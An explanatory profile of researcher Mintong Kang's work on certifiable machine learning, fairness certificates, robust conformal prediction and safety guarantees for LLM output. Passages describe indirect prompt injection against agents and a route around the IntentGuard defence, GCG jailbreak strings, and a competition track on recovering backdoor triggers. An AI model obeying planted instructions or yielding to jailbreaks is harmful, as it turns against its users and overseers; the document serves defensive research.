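# Mintong Kang: career and research on trustworthy and certifiable machine learning

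## Who is Mintong Kang, and how has the career run?

Mintong Kang is a computer scientist who works on the safety and security of artificial intelligence, especially large language models (LLMs), the text-writing systems behind chatbots. Kang designs attacks that expose weaknesses in these systems and defences against them. Kang also develops certificates, which are mathematical proofs that a system will perform no worse than a stated limit.

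On 12 June 2026, Kang's home page listed two current positions, Ph.D. candidate in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), advised by Bo Li, and Student Researcher at Google DeepMind. Kang was previously a research intern at NVIDIA Research and Amazon AWS AI. The page doesn't give a start date or project for the DeepMind position, and either position may have changed since June.

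### Education and first papers

Kang's home page doesn't list a first degree or the year the doctorate began. *MgSvF* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2020) lists Kang at the College of Computer Science and Technology at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, and a paper from September 2021 still lists Kang at Zhejiang. The curriculum vitae of Linyi Li, then a doctoral student of Bo Li, lists Kang as an undergraduate research intern from November 2021 to May 2022 and afterwards as a PhD student at UIUC. Kang was therefore very probably an undergraduate at Zhejiang until 2022 and may have started at Illinois that autumn, but none of these sources confirms the start date or specifies a degree from Zhejiang.

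*MgSvF*, with Kang as third of six authors, is about image classifiers that have to keep learning new classes. A classifier first studies many images of, say, 60 kinds of object, then meets five new kinds at a time, with only five images of each and no access to the old images. It forgets the old classes if it adapts quickly but never learns the new ones if it adapts slowly. Zhao and colleagues split the network's internal description of an image into frequency components and found that the low-frequency components preserved old knowledge best. They then trained two versions of the network, a slow one held close to its earlier low-frequency components and a fast one trained at ten times the learning rate. The final classifier combined the image descriptions from both versions.

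Kang's first paper as lead author, *Data, Assemble*, was on medical imaging and had three co-authors at Johns Hopkins University. Hospitals label their X-ray collections for different diseases, so an image without a pneumonia label may still show pneumonia. Kang, Lu and colleagues (2021) treated each disease as a yes-or-no question. They trained a model on the answers each collection contained and used the model's sharpened predictions as provisional answers for the rest.

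They claimed that a model recognizes one class better if it is also trained on labels that identify the other images. They measured this with the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (50% is guessing). For the handwritten digit zero, this rose from 98.8% to 99.7% when the other digits had their own labels instead of a shared "not zero" label, with the same number of images. For five chest diseases in the CheXpert collection, the average rose from 82.6% to 87.2% when the model also learned the remaining labels.

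The next experiment merged two X-ray datasets that had no labels in common. The score for atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, rose from 58.0% to 74.9%, and the score for pneumonia rose from 46.3% to 56.3%. These gains are harder to interpret because the pneumonia model did worse than guessing before the merge and only slightly better after it. The merged set also had twice as many images, so the larger amount of data may explain some of the improvement.

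### From certificates to language models

Kang began working on guarantees during the undergraduate internship, which led to *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022). The paper, with Kang and Linyi Li as joint first authors, proves a limit on a classifier's loss when the population it serves changes. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, selected it as a Spotlight. A second Spotlight paper that year, with Kang as third author, dealt with fairness in federated learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their data.

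Kang's first LLM paper, DecodingTrust, followed in 2023. It was a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT models and won a NeurIPS Outstanding Paper Award. Kang continued to work on certification in 2024, publishing three papers. COLEP and Rob-FCP certify classifiers that output a set of possible answers, and C-RAG extends certification to text from LLMs that look up documents before they reply.

Certification later became a smaller part of Kang's work. Six of the 22 papers on the home page have a form of "certify" in the title, and five of those appeared by 2024. Of the nine papers from 2025 conferences, only C-SafeGen has one in its title. Most of the others are about attacking or protecting LLMs, multimodal systems that also handle images or sound, and agents, which are LLMs that can take actions such as browsing the web or sending email.

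### The internship papers

Kang's two completed internships each produced a paper with a footnote identifying the internship. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025), from the Amazon internship, tries to correct bias in diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little predicted noise at each step. When asked for engineers, such models often draw more men than women. Users decide what counts as "fair" and may choose equal numbers or the proportions found in society.

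FairGen keeps a record of what the model has drawn for similar prompts and uses it to choose, for example, a woman for the next picture. A language model then writes two versions of the prompt that differ only in gender, and the diffusion model predicts the noise for each. The difference between the two predictions gives the direction in which to push the picture:

guided noise = γ × (noise for the original prompt) + (1 − γ) × I × (noise for version one − noise for version two)

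Here I is +1 or −1, depending on which version the record specifies, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the original prompt.

The record matters because earlier methods in effect tossed a coin for each picture. Even if every picture matched its toss, a batch of 100 meant to be half women would split 60 to 40 or worse nearly 6% of the time. Kang and colleagues report a 68.5% reduction in gender bias on the image model Stable Diffusion 2. They also used Stable Diffusion 2 to tune the prompt-writing model, which may have inflated that figure. To test harder cases, they built a benchmark of 2,000 prompts, including scenes from healthcare, finance and criminal justice.

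At NVIDIA, Kang worked on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that an LLM agent will read. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* that these instructions do harm only if the model acts on them. Their system, IntentGuard, makes the model list the instructions it is about to follow, once at the start of its written reasoning and again at the end. Ordinary software then searches the input for the source of each instruction. If an instruction comes from an untrusted passage, IntentGuard either asks the user for confirmation or blanks out the passage and runs the model again.

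The authors tested this on Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, against PAIR, a method in which a second LLM keeps rewriting the attack until it works. The share of successful attacks fell from 100% to 8.5% for the model Qwen3-32B, and from 72.6% to 10.9% for gpt-oss-20B. The authors acknowledge that the defence depends on the model writing an instruction down before obeying it. An attack that gets the model to act on an unlisted instruction would get past the defence.

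Neither paper dates the internship. The preprints are from March 2025 (FairGen) and December 2025 (IntentGuard), so Kang had done the work by then.

### Collaborators and service

Bo Li co-authored 19 of the 22 papers, all but *MgSvF*, *Data, Assemble* and *FairGen*. She is an associate professor at Illinois who works on trustworthy machine learning, according to her profiles at the Information Trust Institute, a research institute at UIUC, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder. A copy of her own home page, with no news item later than 2023, instead lists the University of Chicago. According to that page, the long-term goal of her group, the Secure Learning Lab, is systems that are "robust, private, and generalizable with guarantees". Kang's early turn to certificates fits that goal closely.

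Linyi Li, who helped mentor Kang during the internship, finished a doctorate under Bo Li in 2023 and is now an assistant professor at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Linyi Li and Kang have co-authored four papers, all on fairness or certification. Nezihe Merve Gürel shared first authorship of COLEP with Kang and also worked on C-RAG.

Dawn Song is a co-author on five of Kang's papers, all of them with Bo Li. Kang's connection to Song probably came through Li, who thanked Song as an influence from her time at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI*, a news article from the Siebel School, UIUC's computing school. After Li, Kang's most frequent co-authors in the LLM work are Chejian Xu, with seven papers, and Zhaorun Chen and Jiawei Zhang, with six each. The papers with Chen and Zhang all date from 2025 or 2026.

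Kang is listed first on 13 of the 22 papers and shares first authorship on three of those. The large evaluations are team efforts. DecodingTrust has 19 authors, including six joint first authors, and the 2026 DecodingTrust-Agent Platform has 17, including eleven joint first authors. Kang is a joint first author on both, but the author lists do not show which part of the work was Kang's.

Kang was also one of 15 organizers of the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety at NeurIPS 2024, alongside Xu, Chen, Zhang and Bo Li. *CLAS 2024* (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes three tracks. In the jailbreaking track, contestants tried to get harmful output from protected LLMs. In another, they received a code-writing model with hundreds of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, and had to work out the trigger for each target. The last track used the same task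 with agents, and the targets were malicious actions.

The home page also lists Kang as an organizer of KLR, a workshop at the ICML conference in 2023. Gürel, Li and colleagues, in *Knowledge and Logical Reasoning in the Era of Data-driven Learning*, describe it as a meeting on combining systems that learn from data with systems that reason by explicit rules. Kang is not among the six organizers named on the conference's page, so the evidence for the role is Kang's own listing. Kang has reviewed for ICML and NeurIPS every year since 2022, and for several other venues. In spring 2025, Kang was a teaching assistant for UIUC's CS 441, Applied Machine Learning.

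The short biography on Kang's home page is the most direct account of the work's purpose, which Kang describes as "uncovering emerging risks in frontier models and building reliable mechanisms to mitigate them". Kang names automatic red-teaming, robust guardrails and certifiable safety guarantees as the main lines of research. The page has no interview or statement on AI policy.

### Tests, guardrails and certificates

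An LLM learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and writes its reply one piece at a time. Its developers do not write a rule for each answer, so they cannot read its code to find out how it will handle an unusual prompt, and have to test the model or prove something about its behavior instead.

A guardrail is a separate model or rule system that checks an LLM's inputs or outputs. In a bank's chatbot, a guardrail might block a request for help with forging a cheque, or a reply that contains another customer's account number. Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail in order to find its weaknesses. In automatic red-teaming, software generates the attacks.

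A red-team test covers only the failures that the testers found. PAIR gets past IntentGuard in 8.5% of attempts, so a stronger attacker can do at least that well, but the test doesn't measure how much better.

A certificate gives an upper limit on how often a model fails, including on inputs nobody has tested. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from those that users send, and the model handles every one safely. If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, since 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. The developer can then state with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 0.3% of such prompts. The limit applies only to prompts that arrive in the same way, so it does not cover prompts that an attacker writes to cause failures, or different questions from a new group of users.

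*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) derives the upper bound in its fairness certificate differently. The proof starts from the worst loss the classifier could have and replaces it, step by step, with quantities that are equal or larger, until it reaches one that a computer can calculate. The true worst-case loss cannot exceed that number as long as the theorem's conditions hold, including that the loss has a fixed maximum. But the number can be well above the true worst case, and then the bound is correct but gives a user very little information.

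## What do the guarantees for classifiers promise?

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, for example loan applicants into good and bad risks or photographs into types of road sign. Kang's fairness certificate guarantees an upper limit on a classifier's average loss, a measure of its mistakes. COLEP and Rob-FCP limit how often a set of possible answers leaves out the correct one. Kang later adapted the tools behind both kinds of guarantee to text generated by LLMs.

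### Loss in a fairer population

In the Adult dataset, a standard test for fairness research, a model predicts from 14 attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A larger share of men than women earn that much, so the model may perform differently in a population where the shares are equal. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* defines a population as fair if each outcome is equally common in every group. The certificate is an upper bound on the model's average loss that holds for every fair population within a chosen Hellinger distance of the training data.

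The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two populations are. If the groups in a population have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and these change to q₁, q₂ and so on, the distance is

H = √(1 − √(p₁q₁) − √(p₂q₂) − …)

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no overlap. If the share of women changes from one-half to one-fifth, the distance is about 0.23.

Infinitely many populations lie within a given distance, so a computer can't check them one by one. The authors therefore split the data by group and outcome. Adult has four such subpopulations: men and women with low pay, and men and women with high pay. If only the sizes of the subpopulations change, the model's loss inside each one stays the same, and the authors can measure it on existing data. In a fair population sex and pay are independent, so the share of high-paid women is simply the share of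 women, k, times the share of high earners, r. This leaves only two unknowns:

maximise k·r·L₁ + k·(1 − r)·L₂ + (1 − k)·r·L₃ + (1 − k)·(1 − r)·L₄, with H no larger than the chosen distance

Here L₁ to L₄ are the four measured losses. The formula multiplies k by r, and a model that errs mainly on high-paid women and low-paid men can produce two separate peaks. The paper calls the problem convex, which would rule this out. A standard solver could stop at the lower peak and report a bound that is too low. A fine search over k and r, which is practical with only two unknowns, avoids this.

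The people within each subpopulation may also change. For this case, the authors use an earlier theorem that bounds the loss from its mean, variance and maximum possible value. They divide the possible shares into small cells, bound the loss in each cell and take the largest of these bounds. The result is looser because the theorem itself may overestimate the loss.

The authors tested small neural networks on six datasets covering income, reoffending, health, law exams, crime and credit. They compared each bound with the losses on 30,000 randomly generated fair populations. When only the subpopulation sizes changed, the bound was usually close to the worst loss they found. On the Adult dataset, they also compared an ordinary model with a hypothetical one that has the same error rate, 14.8%, in every subpopulation. The table gives the upper bounds on the error rate.

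| Hellinger distance | Only sizes change: ordinary model | Only sizes change: equal-error model | People change too: ordinary model | People change too: equal-error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 14.8% | 27.4% | 26.6% |
| 0.3 | 29.7% | 14.8% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 14.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% |

When only the sizes change, the certificate clearly separates the two models. When the people change too, it hardly separates them, so it mostly reflects how much change the user allows. A bound of 82.8% is of little use for a yes-or-no question, where a coin toss is wrong half the time. If the training data are very unequal and the chosen distance is small, there may be no fair population within that distance and therefore no certificate. The authors also warn that the certificate doesn't guarantee fair treatment of any individual.

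### Prediction sets and average coverage

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It turns a classifier's output into a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier and keep back a calibration set, which consists of examples with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each calibration example a score for how badly the model's output fits the true answer. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class.
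3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For n scores and coverage 1 − α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 999 scores and 90% coverage, 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score.
4. For a new input, output every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every class the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 55% to pneumonia, 35% to bronchitis and 10% to "healthy", the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

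The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new example's true-class score is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1st to 1,000th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest.

Coverage is an average over cases and does not guarantee anything about a particular one. A hospital's sets could include the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases but only 45% of those with rare ones. If one patient in ten has a rare disease, overall coverage is still 90%. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) points out that the guarantee also holds however inaccurate the model is. A poor model produces larger sets, so set size matters too. A set that lists every class always includes the right one but is useless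 to the user.

### COLEP and altered inputs

An attacker who slightly changes the pixels of a photograph breaks exchangeability, because the calibration images are unaltered. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that standard conformal prediction loses its coverage under such attacks. Their remedy, RSCP, uses randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the model's outputs. This average changes slowly as the image changes, and a formula gives the maximum change. At the noise level that COLEP uses for its certificates, an attack can move a smoothed probability of 90% no lower than 78% and no higher than 96%.

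Kang had already worked on robustness to altered inputs in *FaShapley* (2023). The method prunes a neural network based on estimates of how much each neuron contributes, with the aim of keeping the smaller network certifiably robust.

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) adds knowledge about what the classes look like. It uses extra models, each trained to recognize one concept, such as an octagonal shape, and rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon". A probabilistic circuit, which is a network of additions and multiplications, then weights every combination of class and concept, giving more weight to those that obey the rules, and converts the totals back into probabilities.

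Suppose an attack makes the main model 90% sure that a speed limit sign is a stop sign, while the octagon model correctly finds no octagon. "Stop sign, no octagon" breaks the rule, so its weight stays at 0.9. "No stop sign, no octagon" obeys the rule, so its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e^1.5, or about 0.45, where 1.5 is the rule strength the authors chose. The corrected probability of a stop sign is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.45), or about 67%, so the wrong answer is less likely than before but still the most likely one.

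The authors carry the smoothing limits through the circuit to find the highest and lowest corrected probabilities an attack could cause. They can then give each calibration image its worst possible score, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets to compensate for an attack. Or they can keep the ordinary threshold and calculate how far coverage might fall.

The 90% coverage that the paper guarantees for COLEP's final set doesn't follow from the construction alone. COLEP treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and its final set contains the classes for which "yes" remains possible. Conformal prediction ensures 90% coverage for each question separately. With ten equally common classes, however, a model can reach 90% on every question by always predicting "no", which leaves the final set empty. The measured coverage is therefore better evidence than the stated guarantee.

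The authors measured it with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, on three image collections. Their target was 90% coverage.

| Images | RSCP: coverage | RSCP: average set size | COLEP: coverage | COLEP: average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 96.8% | 2.36 | 97.0% | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 91.0% | 3.56 | 92.3% | 2.55 |
| AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 92.3% | 5.98 | 95.2% | 4.57 |

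Both methods met the target, and COLEP's sets were 10% to 28% smaller. The road-sign figures exactly match those the paper reports for a simpler attack called PGD, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

COLEP depends on people to supply correct rules, and it used 187 rules for AwA2. One example rule for the road signs is that speed limit signs are square, but German ones are round.

### Rob-FCP and dishonest participants

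Several hospitals may want to calibrate a shared model without pooling patient records. In federated conformal prediction (FCP), each hospital sends a summary of its scores to a server, which computes a common threshold. A hospital can distort that threshold by sending false scores, by mistake or on purpose.

If 40% of all scores are false zeros, the 90% point of the combined list is only the 83% point of the honest scores, so coverage falls to about 83%. If the false scores are ones instead, the threshold rises to the maximum and every prediction set includes every class.

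*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces Rob-FCP, which removes suspicious participants before computing the threshold. Each participant sends a histogram showing the share of its scores in each of several ranges, and Rob-FCP measures how far apart the histograms are. If six of ten participants are honest, it calculates each participant's average distance to its five nearest neighbours and keeps the six with the lowest averages. A dishonest participant who imitates an honest one may get through, but then its scores do little damage. The method requires an honest majority and works better when the honest participants have similar data.

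The table gives coverage and average set size when 40% of participants are dishonest. The target is again 90%.

| Data | No dishonest participants | False low scores: FCP | False low scores: Rob-FCP | False high scores: FCP | False high scores: Rob-FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8%, 2.31 | 82.9%, 1.76 | 89.7%, 2.32 | 100%, 10 | 89.2%, 2.35 |
| Sleep stages | 89.7%, 1.35 | 83.5%, 1.10 | 90.1%, 1.37 | 100%, 6 | 90.1%, 1.37 |
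| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 89.9%, 42.4 | 82.5%, 27.8 | 90.3%, 43.5 | 100%, 200 | 90.4%, 43.7 |

Rob-FCP comes very close to the results without dishonest participants. (The paper's text describes the two attacks the wrong way round. Both this paper and COLEP also print "largest" for "smallest" in the threshold rule, which would give about 10% coverage if taken literally.)

In these tests, Rob-FCP is given the true number of dishonest participants. When a quarter were dishonest on Tiny-ImageNet, coverage was 90.8% with the correct share, 86.8% with an assumed share of 5% and 88.0% with an assumed share of 45%. The paper also provides a method for estimating the number from the histograms when it is unknown.

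The proved guarantee is much weaker than the measured results. It subtracts several penalties from the target coverage, and the main one shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. With ten participants, one of them dishonest, 10,000 examples each, and histograms with ten ranges, the formula guarantees coverage of 37% at best, at 90% confidence. With a million examples each, it guarantees about 85%. Kang and colleagues report that their bounds were tight on Tiny-ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the formula because the dataset has only 20,000 images outside its training set.

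### Later methods

COLEP used 100,000 rounds of random sampling in the smoothing step to certify its coverage. More recent methods need far fewer rounds and are also designed to keep the sets small.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski record only whether each noisy score passes a cutoff. They then need only one smoothing limit for the whole procedure, whereas earlier methods calculated one for every calibration or test image. On CIFAR-10, they got smaller prediction sets with about 150 noisy copies per image than earlier methods did with far more.

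Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy of each image. They apply the smoothing limit to the coverage of the whole procedure instead of to individual scores. At COLEP's noise level, for instance, an attack can reduce 96% coverage to no less than 90%, so a user who wants 90% coverage under attack can calibrate for a little over 96% on noisy images. They report smaller sets than methods that use about 100 copies.

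Another approach limits the network itself. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate, so the worst possible score follows from the network's design. Scholten and Günnemann (2025) address a different threat, tampering with the training data. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, they combine models trained on separate parts of the data.

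Some of the reduction in computation comes from offering a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certify a classifier's single top answer. Standard smoothing guarantees, with high confidence, that a small change to a particular image won't alter the answer. Their check limits wrong approvals only on average, to 5% of inputs in their main test. On the image collection ImageNet, it cut the certification step from 1,950 runs of the model to one, but approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for standard smoothing.

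The one-copy method works with any classifier, so in principle it could take COLEP's corrected probabilities as input. This might keep the smaller sets that COLEP gets from its rules while requiring much less computation.

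## What can be guaranteed about text that a language model writes?

Prediction sets suit classifiers, which choose from a fixed list. An LLM can phrase a correct answer in countless ways, too many for a practical set to contain. Kang's certificates for LLMs therefore put an upper limit on the generation risk, which is the average score when each text is rated from 0 to 1 for how bad it is.

### C-RAG's settings and risk score

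*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) certifies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetches relevant material and gives it to the LLM along with the question. In C-RAG, the material consists of solved examples. For instance, an LLM writing a subject line for an email first sees similar emails with their subject lines.

The user sets the number of examples to retrieve, the number of replies the LLM writes to each question, and a similarity threshold for rejecting new replies that are too close to earlier ones.

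In the experiments, the risk of a reply is 1 minus its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words the reply shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. ROUGE-L doesn't measure truth or safety. If the reference is "The meeting is on Thursday", the reply "The meeting is on Tuesday" has a risk of only 0.2, although it gets the day wrong. The correct reply "We gather this Thursday" has a risk of 0.78. The mathematics works for any score between 0 and 1, so a developer could use a better one.

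When the LLM writes several replies, C-RAG counts only the risk of the best one. A user has no reference answer to identify it, so they may pick a reply whose risk is higher than the certified bound.

### A bound for one setting, or a list of settings

The first guarantee takes a fixed setting and gives an upper bound on its average risk, which the authors call the conformal generation risk. They run the system on a calibration set of n examples and measure the average risk R. For confidence 1 − δ, the bound is the smaller of b₁ and b₂, which solve these equations:

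R × ln(R/b₁) + (1 − R) × ln((1 − R)/(1 − b₁)) = ln(1/δ)/n

P(at most nR heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability b₂) = δ/e

Here e is about 2.718, and nR is rounded up. Solving either equation gives a true average so high that an observed average as low as this one would be unlikely.

Suppose 1,000 calibration examples have an average risk of 0.20 and the developer wants 90% confidence. The right side of the first equation is ln(10)/1,000, or 0.0023, which gives b₁ = 0.228. The right side of the second is 0.1/e, or 3.7%. A coin that lands heads 22.4% of the time has about a 3.7% chance of showing at most 200 heads in 1,000 tosses, so b₂ = 0.224. The bound is the smaller value, 0.224.

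The proof of this result, Proposition 1, limits the average risk across replies, but the paper states it as a limit on a single reply, whose risk would be at most 0.224 with 90% probability. A limit on the average doesn't imply this. If one reply in five has risk 1 and the others have risk 0, the average is 0.20, but a reply exceeds 0.224 one time in five. The 90% means that a randomly drawn calibration set has at least a 90% chance of giving a bound that the true average doesn't exceed. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which uses the same kind of risk control, describes its own guarantee as a limit on risk across the population. C-RAG also states, in its discussion of limitations, that individual replies can have excessive risk.

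For the second guarantee, C-RAG takes a target risk and returns a list of settings that meet it. For each setting, it calculates a p-value, which limits the chance of seeing an average risk this low if the true risk were above the target. Testing more settings makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so C-RAG divides the permitted error among them. With 20 settings and 90% confidence, each needs a p-value of at most 0.1/20, or 0.005.

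With a target risk of 0.25 and 1,000 calibration examples, a setting with an observed risk of 0.20 has a p-value below 0.001 and passes. A setting with an observed risk of 0.22 has a p-value of about 0.04 and fails, although it probably meets the target. If every setting fails, the list is empty.

### When the questions change

The questions that users ask may differ from those in the calibration set. C-RAG's Theorem 2 extends the bound to any population within a chosen Hellinger distance ρ, the measure that Kang's fairness certificate also uses. It first raises the observed average:

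raised average = R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × √V + sampling allowance

V is the variance of the risk across the calibration examples. With the same numbers as before, a variance of 0.04 and a distance of 0.1, the formula gives 0.200 + 0.016 + 0.056 + 0.113 = 0.385. Applying the equations of Proposition 1 to 0.385, at a stricter confidence level, gives the theorem's bound of about 0.43.

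Only part of the increase from 0.224 comes from the change in population. The next table separates the two causes for this illustration.

| Hellinger distance | Bound with 1,000 calibration examples | Bound with unlimited calibration examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Even at distance 0, Theorem 2 gives 0.33, compared with 0.224 from Proposition 1, so about half of the rise to 0.43 is an allowance for sampling error. More calibration data would remove most of that allowance.

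Even a small change in users' questions can also produce a distance of 0.1. If 2% of the questions are of a kind that never appears in the calibration set, the distance is already 0.1, and at 8% it is 0.2. Developers usually can't measure the distance in advance because they don't know the future questions. Kang and colleagues suggest collecting calibration examples that resemble the expected questions as closely as possible, and they note that doing this in real time could be slow and expensive.

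### The evidence from 2024

The C-RAG paper reports tests with Llama-2-7b, a 2023 LLM from Meta that is far weaker than current models. The LLM wrote email subject lines (the AESLC dataset), sentences from a given list of concepts (CommonGen) and descriptions of structured data (DART and E2E). Four retrieval models chose examples for it from more than six million documents in 30 public datasets: BM25, which matches words; two general-purpose models, from BAAI and OpenAI, that compare meanings; and Biencoder-SFT, which its developers had trained on data from the same tasks.

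The bounds, at 90% confidence, were above the average risks measured on randomly drawn test sets, sometimes by only about 0.001. Retrieving more examples lowered the bound for all four retrieval models and was more effective than letting the LLM write more replies. Biencoder-SFT usually gave the lowest bound.

Kang and colleagues then simulated a change in the population by weighting some test examples more than others. The bounds held and remained informative up to a Hellinger distance of 0.2. This is a mild test because the questions still came from the same datasets.

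The paper also proves that retrieval lowers the bound, but for a much simpler model. The proof assumes a transformer (the type of network behind most LLMs) with a single layer, while Llama-2-7b has 32. It also treats each retrieved example as one token (a word or word fragment), although a real example contains many. Even under these assumptions, and with a very large collection of documents, the proof gives at most a 90% probability that 15 retrieved examples lower the bound.

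Two parts of the argument also seem to conflict. A transformer divides its attention among the examples in shares that add up to 1. If d is the smallest share that a relevant example receives, at most 1/d examples can be relevant. The theorem requires more than 2/d examples, so fewer than half of them can be relevant. But the paper also derives that about nine in ten will be relevant when the collection is large. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that retrieval helps than the proof is.

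### Stricter targets and later certificates

C-RAG always produces a bound, but the bound may be higher than a user can accept. In *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) set the acceptable error rate in advance. Their system shows an answer only if a score passes a threshold, and it certifies the error rate among the answers shown. An answer counts as an error if the retrieved documents don't support everything in it.

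The system never certified an error rate of 10% on either of two test collections, and it never certified 20% on RAGTruth. On question answering from HaluEval, where half of the answers were wrong to begin with, it certified 20% in all 200 runs without added privacy protection, but it showed only 14% of the answers to do so. On separate test data, an average of 10.5% of the shown answers were wrong, but the sample was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 24%.

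Akter and colleagues cite C-RAG as the work that established this kind of certification for RAG, but they didn't test it, so their results don't show that its bounds are wrong. Their own certificate must meet a stricter requirement, since it has to remain valid however often the operator checks the results and whenever the operator stops. They also found that the choice of score mattered a great deal, and that the best score on one collection could fail on another.

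A system can also meet an accuracy guarantee by removing most of what it writes. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines methods that delete doubtful statements from RAG answers. An empty answer contains no false statements, so the paper also measures how often answers are non-empty and whether they still contain enough information.

Some newer guarantees are weaker than C-RAG's in another respect, because they hold only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), for example, presents a rule for choosing which of an LLM's solutions to submit and limits the average rate of wrong submissions. With 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%, the rule lets through at most 18 wrong calibration answers, and the expected rate of wrong submissions on a new problem is at most 19/301, or 6.3%. C-RAG's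 bound holds for at least 90% of calibration sets, which is more useful to a developer who has only one.

### C-SafeGen checks claims as the LLM writes

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use a guardrail while the LLM is still writing, so that the program can correct a reply instead of just blocking it. They first presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025. The method works as follows:

1. The LLM writes until it reaches the likely end of a claim. This is a point where it gives a high probability to a full stop or a new line, and where it has written a minimum amount since the last check.
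2. The guardrail reads the reply so far and gives a probability to "safe" and to each type of harm, such as violence or group hate.
3. If "safe" doesn't lead the most likely harm by more than a chosen margin, the program deletes the latest claim and the LLM writes it again. With a margin of 0.5, a reply that scores 70% for "safe" and 25% for violence has a lead of 0.45, so the claim goes.
4. If the LLM gets stuck, the program makes random changes to its stored intermediate results so that it tries something different.

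C-SafeGen scores the risk of a finished reply as 1 minus the probability that the guardrail assigns to "safe". It then applies C-RAG's equations to this score. It can either bound the average risk for a given margin or list the margins that meet a target.

The experiments used Llama-3.1 models and harmful requests from two collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added strings of characters that an attack program, GCG, had optimised to make each model comply. C-SafeGen had the lowest average risk of the six methods compared. The measured risk stayed below a target of 0.10 for every certified margin, and larger margins lowered it further.

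C-SafeGen was also faster than best-of-N, which wrote ten full replies and kept the safest. C-SafeGen took about 7 seconds per request, while best-of-N took more than 40. Storing the guardrail's intermediate results, so that it didn't have to reread approved claims, reduced C-SafeGen's time to less than 5 seconds.

GCG optimised its strings against the LLM alone. An attacker who also targets the guardrail would produce different prompts, and the certificate wouldn't cover them.

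### What the bound means when the guardrail is wrong

These tests used the same guardrail to correct the replies and to score them. C-SafeGen keeps rewriting a reply until it passes the guardrail, so the harmful replies that remain are mostly ones the guardrail fails to detect, and these also get good scores.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an LLM refuses half the time and agrees the other half when asked for dangerous instructions. Everything after a refusal is safe. After an agreement, nine out of ten attempts at the next claim are unsafe, and the guardrail misses one in ten of those. Out of 100 such attempts, the guardrail approves 10 safe ones and 9 unsafe ones, so about 47% of the approved replies that begin with an agreement are unsafe, or about 24% of all replies.

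If the guardrail gives every approved reply a risk of 0, a calibration set of 1,000 requests produces a bound of 0.23%. The true rate of unsafe replies is about 100 times that bound, although C-SafeGen still lowers it from the 45% that the LLM would produce alone. The bound holds only for the guardrail's own scores, and the authors acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality.

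The example also contradicts one of the paper's theorems, which states that C-SafeGen, without the random changes in step 4, produces the same mix of replies as a program that discards every rejected reply and starts again from the beginning. With a perfect guardrail, only 9% of the replies from that program would begin with an agreement, since most such replies get rejected. C-SafeGen goes back only to the end of the last approved claim, so the agreement stays and the share remains 50%. The two methods appear equivalent in the proof because its sum over the rejected attempts contains an extra factor, the chance that a claim passes.

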